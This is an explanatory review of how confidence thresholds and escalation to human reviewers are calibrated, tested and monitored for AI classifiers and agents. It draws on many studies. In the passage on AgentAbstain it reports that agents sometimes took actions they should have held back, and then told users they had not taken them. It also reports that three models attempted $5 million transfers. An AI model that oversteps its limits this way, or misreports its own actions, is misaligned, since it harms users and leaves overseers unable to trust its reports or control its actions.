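Cases are exchangeable if shuffling old and new ones together would make no statistical difference. Public test data can fail this condition. Vangala and Vangala set thresholds on the official development half of a collection of African-language tweets and tested them on the official test half. The labels kept included the correct one only 87.9% of the time, below the 90% target. Random splits of the same tweets met the target.

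An average guarantee can also hide failures in particular groups. In a separate test on news articles in 16 languages, a single threshold met the 90% target overall but reached only 77.5% for Somali. The system mislabelled about one in five of the Somali articles that it labelled without review. Separate thresholds brought every language to about 90%, but raised the share of Somali articles sent to a person from 9.5% to 42.9%. The test used a small, cheap classifier, and a better model would need less review. But Yao and colleagues found a similar problem with current commercial models, where a threshold that met a 5% limit in English exceeded it in 12 of 51 languages. An organisation should therefore test each important group of cases separately, with enough labels for each.

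Other conformal methods try to limit the error rate among accepted answers directly. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) points out that methods designed to keep the right answer in a set of candidates don't generally limit that rate. One published rule, linear expectation constraints, keeps a running total, subtracting the target rate α for each accepted right answer and adding 1 − α for each accepted wrong one. The total is negative when the error rate is below target. The rule picks the most permissive threshold at which the total is low enough.

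But the total can rise above zero and fall back again as the threshold becomes more permissive. Choosing the last threshold at which the total looks acceptable therefore favours lucky samples, as in the simpler methods. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact example in which the rule exceeds its error target. The paper's alternative starts from a threshold already shown to be safe on separate data and relaxes it by a limited number of cases. This gains little when the safe threshold is already close to the limit.

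### READY: sixteen systems and 750 clinical audits

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied held-out testing to agents that audit medical records. Most of the researchers are at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. Their method, Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY), searches for the cheapest way to divide cases between an agent and a reviewer while meeting a reliability target. Reliability is one minus the system error rate.

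In each case, an agent searches a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It answers yes or no, or reports that data are missing or that the case is medically ambiguous, and it states its confidence as a percentage. The researchers ran 16 agent systems on the same 750 cases and split the cases at random into two halves of 375.

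They used the first half to choose a threshold for each system. Since no clinicians reviewed the escalated cases, they assumed that a reviewer would get 90% of them right. The target was 76% reliability, but as a safety margin they chose thresholds that reached at least 81% on the first half. They then applied each threshold, unchanged, to the second half. A system qualified if the 95% lower bound on its reliability was at least 76%.

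For example, Claude Sonnet 5's threshold sent 29.6% of the held-out cases to review, and the model was right on about 83.7% of the remaining 70.4%. With reviewer accuracy set at 90%, the estimated reliability was 0.704 × 83.7% + 0.296 × 90%, or 85.6%. For the lower bound, the researchers replaced 83.7% with the lowest plausible accuracy on the accepted cases, about 79.5%. That gave 82.6%, so Sonnet 5 qualified.

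| System | Accuracy without review | Sent to review | Estimated reliability | 95% lower bound | Weakest reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 79.6% | 76.4% | 89.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | None |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

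GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review. Its stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, so it needed a stricter threshold.

GLM-5.2, an open model, was one of the three most accurate systems and had an estimated reliability just above the target, but it did not qualify because its lower bound was only 72.5%. Only 10.9% of its cases went to review, so even a perfect reviewer would have raised the bound by about one point, which was not enough to qualify. With a larger safety margin of 7.5 points, it would have qualified with 32.0% of cases reviewed.

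Gemini-3.1-Pro's stated confidence took only five distinct values, which left few possible thresholds. Only the one that sent every case to a person reached 81% on the first half. The system therefore qualified only because the researchers assumed that reviewers were 90% accurate. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) also found that coarse stated confidence made it harder to control the error rate precisely.

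Gemini's result also shows that the safety margin can rule out a threshold that would have passed the test. When the researchers lowered the target to 71%, they chose a threshold that sent 33.6% of Gemini's cases to review. Its lower bound on the second half was 80.8%, enough to pass the 76% test, but it had fallen short of the 81% required on the first half. Switching to it after seeing the test results would have defeated the purpose of the test.

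Across 31 reliability targets and all 16 systems, 95% of the thresholds chosen with the margin qualified, compared with 46% of those chosen without it. This is strong evidence that a threshold chosen to just meet its target usually isn't safe enough. But the 95% includes systems that sent everything to review, which automatically qualify whenever the target is no higher than the assumed 90%.

Coarse confidence values also make it hard to compare systems at a single target. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence predicted its errors better than MiniMax's did. But Qwen needed review in 61.9% of cases and MiniMax in only 33.9%, because Qwen's nearest available threshold was much stricter than necessary. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems across a range of targets.

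### The assumed reviewer and the modest target

The "weakest reviewer" figure is the lowest reviewer success rate at which a system would still qualify with its threshold unchanged. For Sonnet 5, accepted cases contribute at least 56.0 percentage points of reliability. Reviewers must supply the other 20.0 points from the 29.6% of cases they receive, so they have to get at least 67.7% of those right. For GPT-5.6-Luna, reviewers have to be right on at least 89.0% of escalated cases, so the system would no longer qualify if the assumed 90% were more than one percentage point too high.

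An organisation can use this figure as a requirement and check whether its own reviewers meet it. It must measure their success rate on the cases that the system escalates and allow for the sample size. If GPT-5.6-Luna's reviewers got 182 of 200 escalated cases right, their success rate would be 91%, but its lower bound would be about 87%, so the test would not show that they met the requirement.

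The assumption also affects the comparison between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5. The researchers repeated the whole procedure with different reviewers:

| Assumed reviewer success | GPT-5.4 cases reviewed | Sonnet 5 cases reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| 85% | 49.9% | 29.6% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| 95% | 29.3% | 25.6% |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% |

The gap between how much review Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 need almost disappears if reviewers are always right, but grows to 27 points if they are right 80% of the time. Sonnet 5 never needs more review than GPT-5.4, but how much less it needs depends on the reviewers' accuracy, which nobody measured. All the assumptions also give reviewers the same success rate on every case and for every system, although real clinicians may do worse on harder cases.

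The 76% target is also low, since the best systems were right on 75.7% of the first half without any review. At exactly 76% reliability, nearly one audit in four would be wrong. Even Sonnet 5, which did much better than the target, was wrong on about 16% of the audits that nobody would check. With a target of 80%, people had to review 59.2% of cases for GPT-5.4 and 41.6% for Sonnet 5. At 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of cases to a person. Targets above 90% were impossible, because neither the reviewers nor the accepted cases were more than 90% accurate.

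More cases need review if the agent must investigate soundly as well as reach the right verdict. In 21.9% of all runs, the agent made a serious mistake in its investigation, sometimes despite a correct verdict. Counting those runs as failures raised the average share of cases sent to review, across all systems and targets, from 53.0% to 69.8%. At the 76% target, GPT-5.4 then needed review for 46.9% of cases and Sonnet 5 for 41.6%, which narrowed the gap between them to about five points.

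## Letting the model decide when to ask

So far, a program outside the model has always compared a score with a threshold that someone chose. The email company could instead drop the score and add a line to the prompt telling the model to pass a message to a reviewer whenever it is unsure. Coding agents that pause to ask for clarification already work this way. The model still has a threshold, the level of doubt at which it switches from acting to asking, but nobody set it and it doesn't appear in any log.

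### Inferring a hidden threshold

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) measured this hidden threshold in eight models from four families. For the four main tasks, which came from records of real human decisions, the models had to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would rate higher.

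Each case took two turns. In the first, the model read the case and made a prediction. The prompt also gave an accuracy figure from a simple statistical model, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. In the second turn, the model saw its prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate the case to a person.

For each model, the researchers plotted the escalation rate against the accuracy figure and fitted a straight line. They took the accuracy at which the line crossed 50% escalation as the model's hidden threshold. For example, a model that escalates 80% of cases at 60% accuracy and 40% at 90% accuracy has a hidden threshold of 82.5%.

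| Family | Model and hidden threshold | Model and hidden threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 9B: 56% | 397B: 81% |
| GPT-5 | nano: 91% | mini: 53% |
| Llama | 4 Maverick: 92% | 3.3 70B: over 100% |
| Mistral | Small 24B: 85% | Mixtral 8x7B: over 100% |

A threshold over 100% means that the fitted escalation rate stays above 50% even when the prediction is certain to be right. Model size did not predict the threshold. The larger Qwen model escalated more readily than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini escalated less readily than the smaller GPT-5-nano. The thresholds are rough because they come from straight-line fits, and some models' escalation rates went up and down as accuracy rose.

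Suppose the email model knew its accuracy in each confidence band and applied one of these thresholds exactly. It would escalate 15% of messages with a threshold of 56%, 30% with a threshold of 81%, and half with a threshold of 91%. Switching from the smaller Qwen model to the larger one could therefore double the reviewers' work, even if no one changed a setting.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also removed the accuracy figure and used the escalation rate to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. If the model in the example above escalated 60% of cases without the figure, its line would give a self-estimated accuracy of 75%. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Some errors cancelled out in the averages. GPT-5-mini's self-estimate averaged 80%, close to its real accuracy of 78%, but it was up to 38 points too low on loans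 and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments. The method assumes that removing the figure changes only the model's estimate of its accuracy, not its willingness to escalate, and the experiment can't test that assumption.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, inferred the confidence levels below which models tend to decline a question, without supplying any accuracy figure. They had models answer 1,000 four-option factual questions, recorded the probability of each chosen answer, then repeated the questions with a fifth option to decline. GPT-4o declined half the time when its calibrated confidence was about 77%. The models' choices depended on internal confidence signals. When the researchers altered Gemma 3 27B's internal activity to resemble high or low confidence, the share of questions it declined ranged from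 7.0% to 66.5%.

But GPT-4o used its confidence poorly when deciding which questions to answer. It declined 56.6% of them and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question. Its token probabilities predicted whether its answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.90. Using a threshold on those probabilities to select the same share of questions would have given an accuracy of at least 80%. The comparison is slightly unfair to GPT-4o, because the prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, when in fact every question had one.

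### Telling the model what an error costs

An organisation can try to move the hidden threshold by putting the costs in the prompt. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models that acting on a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating. With a perfect reviewer, the cost rule gives a threshold of 75%. They therefore counted a decision as correct if the model escalated when the accuracy figure was below 75% and acted when it was above.

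| What the model received | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Plus the cost of an error | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Plus more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Plus both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

*Share of escalation decisions that were correct*

For Qwen, neither change helped much alone. Reasoning made its predictions more accurate but also made it escalate less often, so it acted on too many doubtful cases. The runs with reasoning used only 50 cases per condition, compared with 250 for the others, but the gain from combining the two changes is large for both models.

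The models did much worse when they had to estimate their own accuracy. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave models one point for a right answer, nothing for declining and a penalty for a wrong answer, and stated the penalty in the prompt. With a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is at least 91%, and with a penalty of 100, only if it is at least 99%. On very hard exam questions, the models kept answering almost everything, however large the penalty. Telling them to use their confidence to decide made almost no difference, and models with extended reasoning had the same problem.

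The researchers then had a program decide when to decline, using the same confidence information the models had. It compared each model's stated confidence with the threshold implied by the penalty and declined the question if the confidence was too low. This raised the score of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5-mini's average, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. However, every score was still below zero, the score a model would get by declining every question. The stated confidence was too high for even the right threshold to work well, so the program would also have needed to recalibrate it.

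Telling a model what confidence threshold to use gives only loose control over when it declines. Kumaran and colleagues told models to decline whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold. When GPT-4o's calibrated confidence was 80%, it declined half the time at a threshold of only about 46%, although it should have answered every time. The same instruction barely affected Gemma until the threshold was above 80%. Another model wrote 20 paraphrases of the instruction, and 13 of them made Gemma decline more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. A company that relies on such an instruction therefore has to test the exact wording on the model it will use.

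### Training a model to escalate

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the cost calculation. In each example, the response subtracts the accuracy figure in the prompt from 100% to get the error rate, multiplies that by the cost ratio, and escalates if the result exceeds the cost of one escalation. The training covered hotels, loans and Wikipedia comments, with errors costing between 2 and 50 times as much as an escalation. With the original wording, the trained model made the correct decision in 100% of test cases, including those about films, which it had not trained on.

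This shows that the model learned a procedure that works on new subjects, but the procedure is simple arithmetic that a one-line program could do. The hard part of escalation is knowing how likely an answer is to be right, and here the prompt supplied that probability. Real tasks, such as labeling customer emails, rarely come with such a figure.

When the researchers removed the accuracy figure, the share of correct decisions fell to about 84% on the two tasks they tested. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. The 84% overstates how well the model decides, because most of the cost ratios made the decision easy. If an error costs 20 times as much as an escalation, the threshold is 95%, so any estimate between 75% and 85% leads to escalation. The estimate mattered most at a ratio of 4, where the threshold is 75% and the model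 decided correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

A company that already has a reliable accuracy estimate for each case can compare it with a threshold directly, and this training does not supply such estimates to companies that lack them. The experiment is more relevant to an agent that has to combine estimates from several tools with changing costs, but DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested only yes-or-no decisions with known costs.

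### Noticing a gap during a task

Whether an agent asks for help during a long task often depends on whether it notices that something is missing. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 300 programming and database tasks. People had removed or muddled three to five pieces of information in each task. For example, a database question might refer to "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could ask a simulated person, who gave the missing information only if the agent's question was specific enough.

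With all the information supplied, the four main models solved 75% to 89% of tasks within three attempts. When some was missing and they had to find the gaps and ask, they solved 4% to 24%. On the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the gaps, while Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61%. About half of each model's questions were relevant, so the models differed mainly in how many gaps they noticed. But noticing a gap wasn't always enough, because Claude sometimes submitted an answer despite clear evidence in its own reasoning that the answer was wrong.

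Agents have improved a lot since then. In December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3%. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.3%. These unlabelled percentages appear to be the share of tasks solved, but Claude Opus 4.6's score is well above the 24% in the paper, so the scores are best compared only with each other. Even the leading model fails about one task in five, and a real person may answer more slowly or less accurately than the simulated one.

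Training can also improve this skill. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward for the share of gaps found. The model asked better questions and solved more of the tasks kept aside for testing. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa. Unlike the fine-tuning for cost calculations, this method did not depend on an accuracy figure in the prompt. But the rewards still set a threshold for asking. A question earns a positive reward on average if it has more than a 25% chance of addressing a gap, or a lower chance once the final reward is included. An organisation whose experts are expensive might want a much higher threshold, and would have to retrain the model to change it.

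An agent must also recognise when to stop. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks, in which the agent should complete one task and hold back on the other. An agent that always acted or always refused would fail every pair. Of 17 models, the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, models handled 80.6% of the tasks they should complete but only 59.1% of those they should not, and being able to do a task did not make a model better at recognising when to hold back.

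In tasks where the problem appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool had shown the agent the warning sign. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where they should have held back, agents took the action and then told the user they had not taken it. Agents were not noticeably more cautious when a task involved changing something than when it only required a report.

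### When a question is still useful

A question can also come too late to help. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed information from 84 tasks and gave it back at fixed points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. In one set of short tasks using software tools, an agent that never learned the goal succeeded at least once in three attempts 40% of the time. Learning the goal at the 10% point raised this to 78%, but learning it at the 30% point raised it to only 50%, and by the 70% point there was no benefit. Supplying missing data sources helped less. Doing so at the 10% point raised success from 33% to 46%, but doing so later helped only slightly, and after the halfway point it didn't help at all.

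Timing mattered much less in programming tasks. Agents that learned the goal at the 90% point still succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for those that never learned it. Timing may matter less here because code is easy to revise, but each group of tasks was small. In simulated office work, learning the goal at any point made no reliable difference.

Gulati and colleagues also let three models choose when to ask during 300 sessions of office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. They conclude that no model asked at the best time, but the evidence for this is weaker than it seems because they estimated the best time for questions about goals from other kinds of task. The results do show that models given the same tool and tasks can differ widely in how often they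 ask.

### Stopping in mid-answer

Bayesian self-escalation combines an internal signal with a threshold that people can see. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) has a small model hand over to a stronger one partway through an answer. At each token, the system updates its estimate of the chance that the finished answer will be right, and it escalates if the estimate drops below the threshold. It learns to make this estimate from earlier answers marked right or wrong.

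A simple threshold compares handing over now with finishing the answer:

**Threshold = h − (R ÷ E) + (cost of finishing ÷ E)**

Here, h is the stronger model's success rate, R is the cost of handing over and E is the cost of an error. At the last token, the cost of finishing is zero, so the formula reduces to the earlier cost rule. In Shaikh's simulation, h is 0.90, R ÷ E is 0.15 and each of the 40 tokens costs 0.002 times as much as an error. The threshold is 0.828 at the first token and 0.75 at the last.

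This rule escalates too early because it doesn't account for the information the next few tokens might add. The small model in the simulation is right 60% of the time, so its estimate starts near 0.60, and the rule escalates 62% of cases after one token. A better rule works backwards from the last token and calculates at each step whether one more token is worthwhile. It escalated 40% of cases in total, compared with 68% under the first rule, and 96.0% of its final answers were right, compared with 93.4%.

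The test with real models was simpler. It used one fixed threshold throughout and left out the backward calculation, the paper's main theoretical advance. Shaikh ran two Qwen models, of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on 257 programming tasks. The small model alone solved 62.3%. With escalation in mid-answer, the pair solved 74.7% and generated slightly fewer tokens than the small model did alone, because the system abandoned many failing answers early. Escalating only after each answer was finished reached about the same accuracy but took 41% more tokens than the small model alone. The saving in money would be smaller, because a token from the larger model costs more. Shaikh also picked the thresholds on the same tasks used for the comparison.

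A person could take over instead of the stronger model. Stopping early would then save computing but not the reviewer's time, and it would save little computing on a task as short as labeling an email. Stopping early could be more useful for an agent that spends an hour on a task and may do damage along the way, but Shaikh did not test such agents.

The method also fails when the model is confidently wrong. In the simulation, Shaikh gave up to 30% of the failing cases the same signals as successful ones. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7% and the escalation rate from 47% to 37%, because the system treated those cases as safe.

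### Cost, auditability and ease of adjustment

Letting the model decide when to ask takes less computing than some outside signals. It needs at most one short extra turn, whereas measuring agreement among five samples takes five runs. But for the email company, computing costs little compared with a $4 review, so which messages reach the reviewer matters more. If the model applied the company's threshold of 0.85 but overestimated its chance of being correct by 15 points on every message, it would escalate only messages where the true chance was below 0.70. The monthly total would then rise from $30,000 to $34,200.

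An outside score can have the same bias, but the company can find the bias by comparing the logged scores with an audit sample, and then correct it. If the log contains only the model's choice to act or ask, an auditor can count the errors but can't tell whether the model was overconfident or too willing to take risks. The auditor also can't tell how many more messages a stricter policy would have escalated. The model's own explanation is weak evidence, since Liu and colleagues found agents that acted and then claimed to have held back. Shaikh prefers a separate estimate because people can monitor it independently of the decision.

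The outside threshold is also much easier to adjust. If the cost of an error rises from $40 to $400, the company changes 0.85 to 0.94 and uses its old scores to estimate how many more reviews to expect. If the model decides when to ask, the company has to reword the prompt or retrain the model, then measure the effect. The held-out test described earlier works for either design, because the company can freeze a prompt as well as a threshold and count the errors among accepted cases. If the prompt fails the test, though, the company can't fix it by raising a threshold.

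Unlike a score, the model can ask for specific missing information, such as the name of a product the customer forgot to mention, before it does the work. An organisation can therefore let the model ask about gaps and still apply an outside threshold to whatever it finishes without asking. Actions that can't be undone also need a fixed rule. In Liu and colleagues' tests, three models tried to transfer $5 million when they should have held back, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account lacked the money. A rule requiring a person to approve large transfers would have stopped all three, regardless of the models' confidence.

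## Keeping the threshold right after launch

A held-out test checks a threshold on messages the company already has. After launch, customers write about new products, the developer replaces the model and someone edits the prompt. Any of these can change the error rate among accepted messages without anyone noticing.

### The missing labels

The email company's log has human verdicts on only the 3,000 escalated messages, 1,920 of which the model labelled correctly. From these verdicts alone, the model's accuracy could be anywhere between 19.2%, if all 7,000 accepted labels are wrong, and 89.2%, if all are right. Going by the confidence scores, it is probably near the top of that range, but the company needs to find out whether those scores are still reliable.

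Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes it as a form of sample selection bias, in which the cases with known answers differ systematically from the rest.

Retraining on the reviewed messages carries the bias into the next model. The old model was wrong on 36% of those messages but only 13.8% of all messages. If newsletters nearly always score above 0.85, the new training data will contain almost none. Adding accepted messages with the model's own labels restores the mix but teaches the new model the 300 accepted errors. Reviewers' mistakes enter the data too. *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (2022) studies systems whose only labels come from their own reviewers, and warns that an early bias can spread through retraining to both the classifier and the rule that picks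 cases for review.

### A random audit sample

The remedy is to have a person label a random sample of accepted messages without seeing the model's answers. The upper bounds used before launch apply here too. If the model got all n sampled messages right, the 95% upper bound on its error rate on accepted messages is about 3 ÷ n, which is 1% for 300 messages and 3% for 100.

The email company is very unlikely to find no errors in an audit of that size, because 4.3% of its accepted labels are wrong. An audit of 300 labels would find about 13 errors, which puts the upper bound on the error rate at 6.8%. At $4 per label, a monthly audit costs $1,200, a tenth of what the company spends on ordinary reviews.

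The company can audit a larger share of the doubtful messages if it then weights each band's error rate by the number of messages in that band. Suppose it checks 150 messages from each of the two accepted bands and finds 3 errors in the top band (2%) and 15 in the lower one (10%). The raw error rate is 18 out of 300, or 6%. But the top band holds 5,000 of the 7,000 accepted messages, so the correct estimate is 5/7 × 2% + 2/7 × 10%, or 4.3%.

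Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) show in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* that this works even when confidence is badly calibrated, because the scores are used only to sort cases into groups. They simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to exam questions, 80.5% of which were answered correctly. With 200 labels, the estimate was typically off by 2.5 percentage points when each confidence group got labels in proportion to its size, and by 4.6 points when every group got the same number. The equal split did worse because many labels went to groups with few answers.

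Choi and colleagues found that using a second model as the auditor usually takes more human labels than having people audit directly. People still have to label some cases to measure the second model's mistakes. Only 6 of 56 model pairings saved any labels on text questions, and none did on questions with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using it would have required about four times as many human labels as a direct audit. Accuracy is a poor guide to a judge's usefulness here because most of the answers are right. At the email company, a judge that approved every accepted label would be 95.7% accurate but find no errors.

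*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes an ongoing audit of a system in which a model decides whether to show, revise or drop written explanations of recommendations. Each week, people label about 300 explanations drawn from every possible outcome, with extra weight on newer catalogue items. The model's measured performance stayed within the human range every week of a large online trial, but the reviewers repeatedly found kinds of failure that didn't show up in the scores.

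### When review can stop

*Counting the Bandages* uses the 3 ÷ n rule to decide when a kind of work no longer needs review. In its experiment, an AI reviewer checked AI-written financial briefs with nine figures each. The reviewer's instructions counted a full check as 27 minutes and a wrong figure that reached the client as 600 minutes, so the break-even error rate was 27 ÷ 600, or 4.5%. Showing that the rate is below 4.5% takes about 67 clean audits. An automatic comparison with official filings found no errors in 140 briefs, which gives an upper bound of 2.1%, so review could have stopped. This evidence is somewhat weaker than 140 independent audits would provide, because the briefs drew on only 20 sets of filings.

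Under the cost rule, the email company can accept the model's labels when fewer than 15% are wrong. To show that a type of message meets this limit, the company would have to audit 19 of those messages and find no errors, or 49 if an error cost $400 and the limit were 6%. The result holds only for that type of message, and only until the model or the messages change.

An outdated record can also make review worse. The experiment's reviewer was a model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, so its behaviour is only a hint of what people might do. When told that 3% of drafts contained an error, although 30% did, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 briefs and let a wrong figure through in 9 of the 40. When told the true rate, it let none through. Telling it to treat the 3% as unverified made little difference. A company that tells its reviewers how reliable the model is should therefore keep the figure current.

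### What moves a threshold

A new version of the model can change what a score means. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, kept the prompt and the research proposals fixed while replacing the models that scored them. Qwen 3.6 scored proposals about a third of a standard deviation higher than Qwen 3.5 did. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave the same score to 93% of proposals, but wrote specific comments on each one.

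These scores measured quality rather than confidence, but a confidence threshold can fail in the same ways. If the scores shift but keep their order, the company can move the threshold. If the order changes, it has to test the signal again. If nearly every case gets the same score, no threshold will work and the company should keep the old version. Zhang and Yang recommend about 200 test calls on cases of known quality before switching. Mistral's scores didn't collapse on code reviews, so the test should use the kind of case the company handles.

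In *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), replacing a small Qwen model with a weaker one while keeping the old threshold raised the miss rate from 8.9% to 15.4%. With a threshold fitted to the new model, the miss rate stayed at 8.9%.

An update that improves average accuracy can still break cases that used to work. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The old versions had solved between 43 and 125 problems in one programming test, and each update broke 10 to 17 of these. No single signal reliably predicted which answers an update would break.

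*RADE* (2026) proposes running a fixed set of cases through both versions and counting how many change route, for example from accept to escalate. The company can then inspect those cases. The company should also compare the labels, because a message that both versions accept may have a new, wrong label.

An organisation that rents its model may not know when the provider changes the system. *Silent Updates* (2026) uses "silent updates" to mean undisclosed changes that materially affect a system's behaviour, including changes to safety filters or routing that leave the model itself unchanged. One of the three services that Yao and colleagues tested had no version number in its model name. The organisation should therefore rerun its fixed test set on a schedule as well as after announced updates.

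Changing the prompt can affect how often people must step in as much as changing the model does, especially when the model decides when to ask for help. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), GPT-4o declined 72% of a set of factual questions when the prompt included a cautionary note and 35% when it didn't.

New kinds of case can raise the error rate even if the software stays the same. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested small models on unfamiliar subjects, changed label frequencies, requests that fit none of the labels, and altered lists of labels. The thresholds had been certified on other data to keep the error rate within 10%. When the threshold applied to the top label's probability, the error rate exceeded 10% in 5 to 15 of 27 tests, depending on the model. When it applied to a learned score that combined several signals,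 the error rate exceeded 10% in 3 to 5 tests.

Monitoring confidence alone missed most changes in label frequency. Comparing the labels assigned in the last 50 cases with their usual frequencies caught 95% to 99% of these changes. The email company could track its share of "refund request" labels this way without human labelling, though it couldn't tell from the count whether the labels are right.

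### Reading three rates together

The company can watch the intervention rate, the error rate in the audit sample and the correction rate, which is the share of escalated labels that reviewers change. The table shows how changes would affect the email system at a threshold of 0.85. Except in the last row, reviewers correct every wrong label and change no right ones.

| Intervention rate | Audit error rate | Correction rate | Likely cause |
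|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.3% | 36% | No change |
| 15% | 7.4% | 50% | A new model or prompt gives higher scores with the same accuracy |
| 50% | 2.0% | 26% | A new model or prompt gives lower scores with the same accuracy |
| 20% | 3.3% | 36% | 5,000 extra easy messages arrive |
| 36% | 4.3% | 42% | 1,000 messages of a new kind arrive; the model is wrong on 60% and gives them low scores |
| 27% | 11.3% | 36% | 1,000 messages of a new kind arrive; the model is wrong on 60% but gives them high scores |
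| 30% | 13.8% | 14% | The scores no longer separate right labels from wrong ones |
| 30% | 4.3% | 18% | Reviewers miss half of the wrong labels |

The most dangerous change is a new kind of message that the model gets wrong with high confidence. Accepted errors triple from 300 to 900, but the intervention rate falls slightly and the correction rate stays the same, so without an audit the system would seem to have improved.

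A fall in the correction rate could mean a better model, a broken signal or careless reviewers. The audit can expose a broken signal, and a second check of some reviewed messages can expose careless reviewing. Recording who reviewed each case also helps. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) compares an agent's quality scores before and after each software release and adjusts for differences between reviewers, so that scores that drop because a strict reviewer handled more cases that week aren't mistaken for a decline in the agent.

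The intervention and correction rates come from thousands of messages, so large changes show up within days. The audit is slower because it covers only 300 messages a month. If the accepted error rate rose from 4.3% to 7.4%, a monthly audit would find about 22 errors instead of 13, which would rarely happen by chance. A rise to 5% would add only two errors and could go unnoticed for many months.

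### Letting the audits move the threshold

A system can also use audit results to adjust the threshold automatically. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that escalates every case below the threshold and spot-checks a small random share of those above it. The method aims to keep the share of the model's errors that go unchecked at a chosen target.

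Suppose the target is 20% and the system spot-checks 5% of accepted messages. Each error that reviewers find below the threshold lowers the threshold by 0.2 of a small, fixed step. Each error found in a spot check raises it by (1 − 0.05 − 0.20) ÷ 0.05, or 15 steps, because it represents about 20 accepted errors. In a normal month with the threshold at 0.85, reviewers find 1,080 errors below the threshold and about 15 in spot checks. The errors below the threshold lower it by 216 steps and the spot-check errors raise it by 225, so it hardly moves. If the 1,000 confidently mislabelled messages arrived, spot checks would find about 45 errors, which would push the threshold up by 675 steps.

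The target limits the share of the model's errors that go unchecked, which is different from the accepted error rate. Over time, this share approaches the target even if the model or the cases change, provided that errors keep occurring steadily and the auditor is always right. The guarantee applies to the long-run average, so many errors can get through while the threshold adjusts. In tests on screening harmful requests and labelling text and images, the share stayed close to the target, though some versions of the method slightly exceeded it. Another version limits accepted errors as a share of all cases.

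### From Seattle to Kentucky

Moving a system to a new site can also increase both its errors and its reviewers' workload. *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification* (Hands, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines OncoID, a classifier that picks out the pathology reports a cancer registry needs to record. It is a specialised neural network, much smaller than a language model. Its developers trained it on reports from Seattle, where it was 98.6% accurate. In Kentucky, it sent staff many reports they didn't need.

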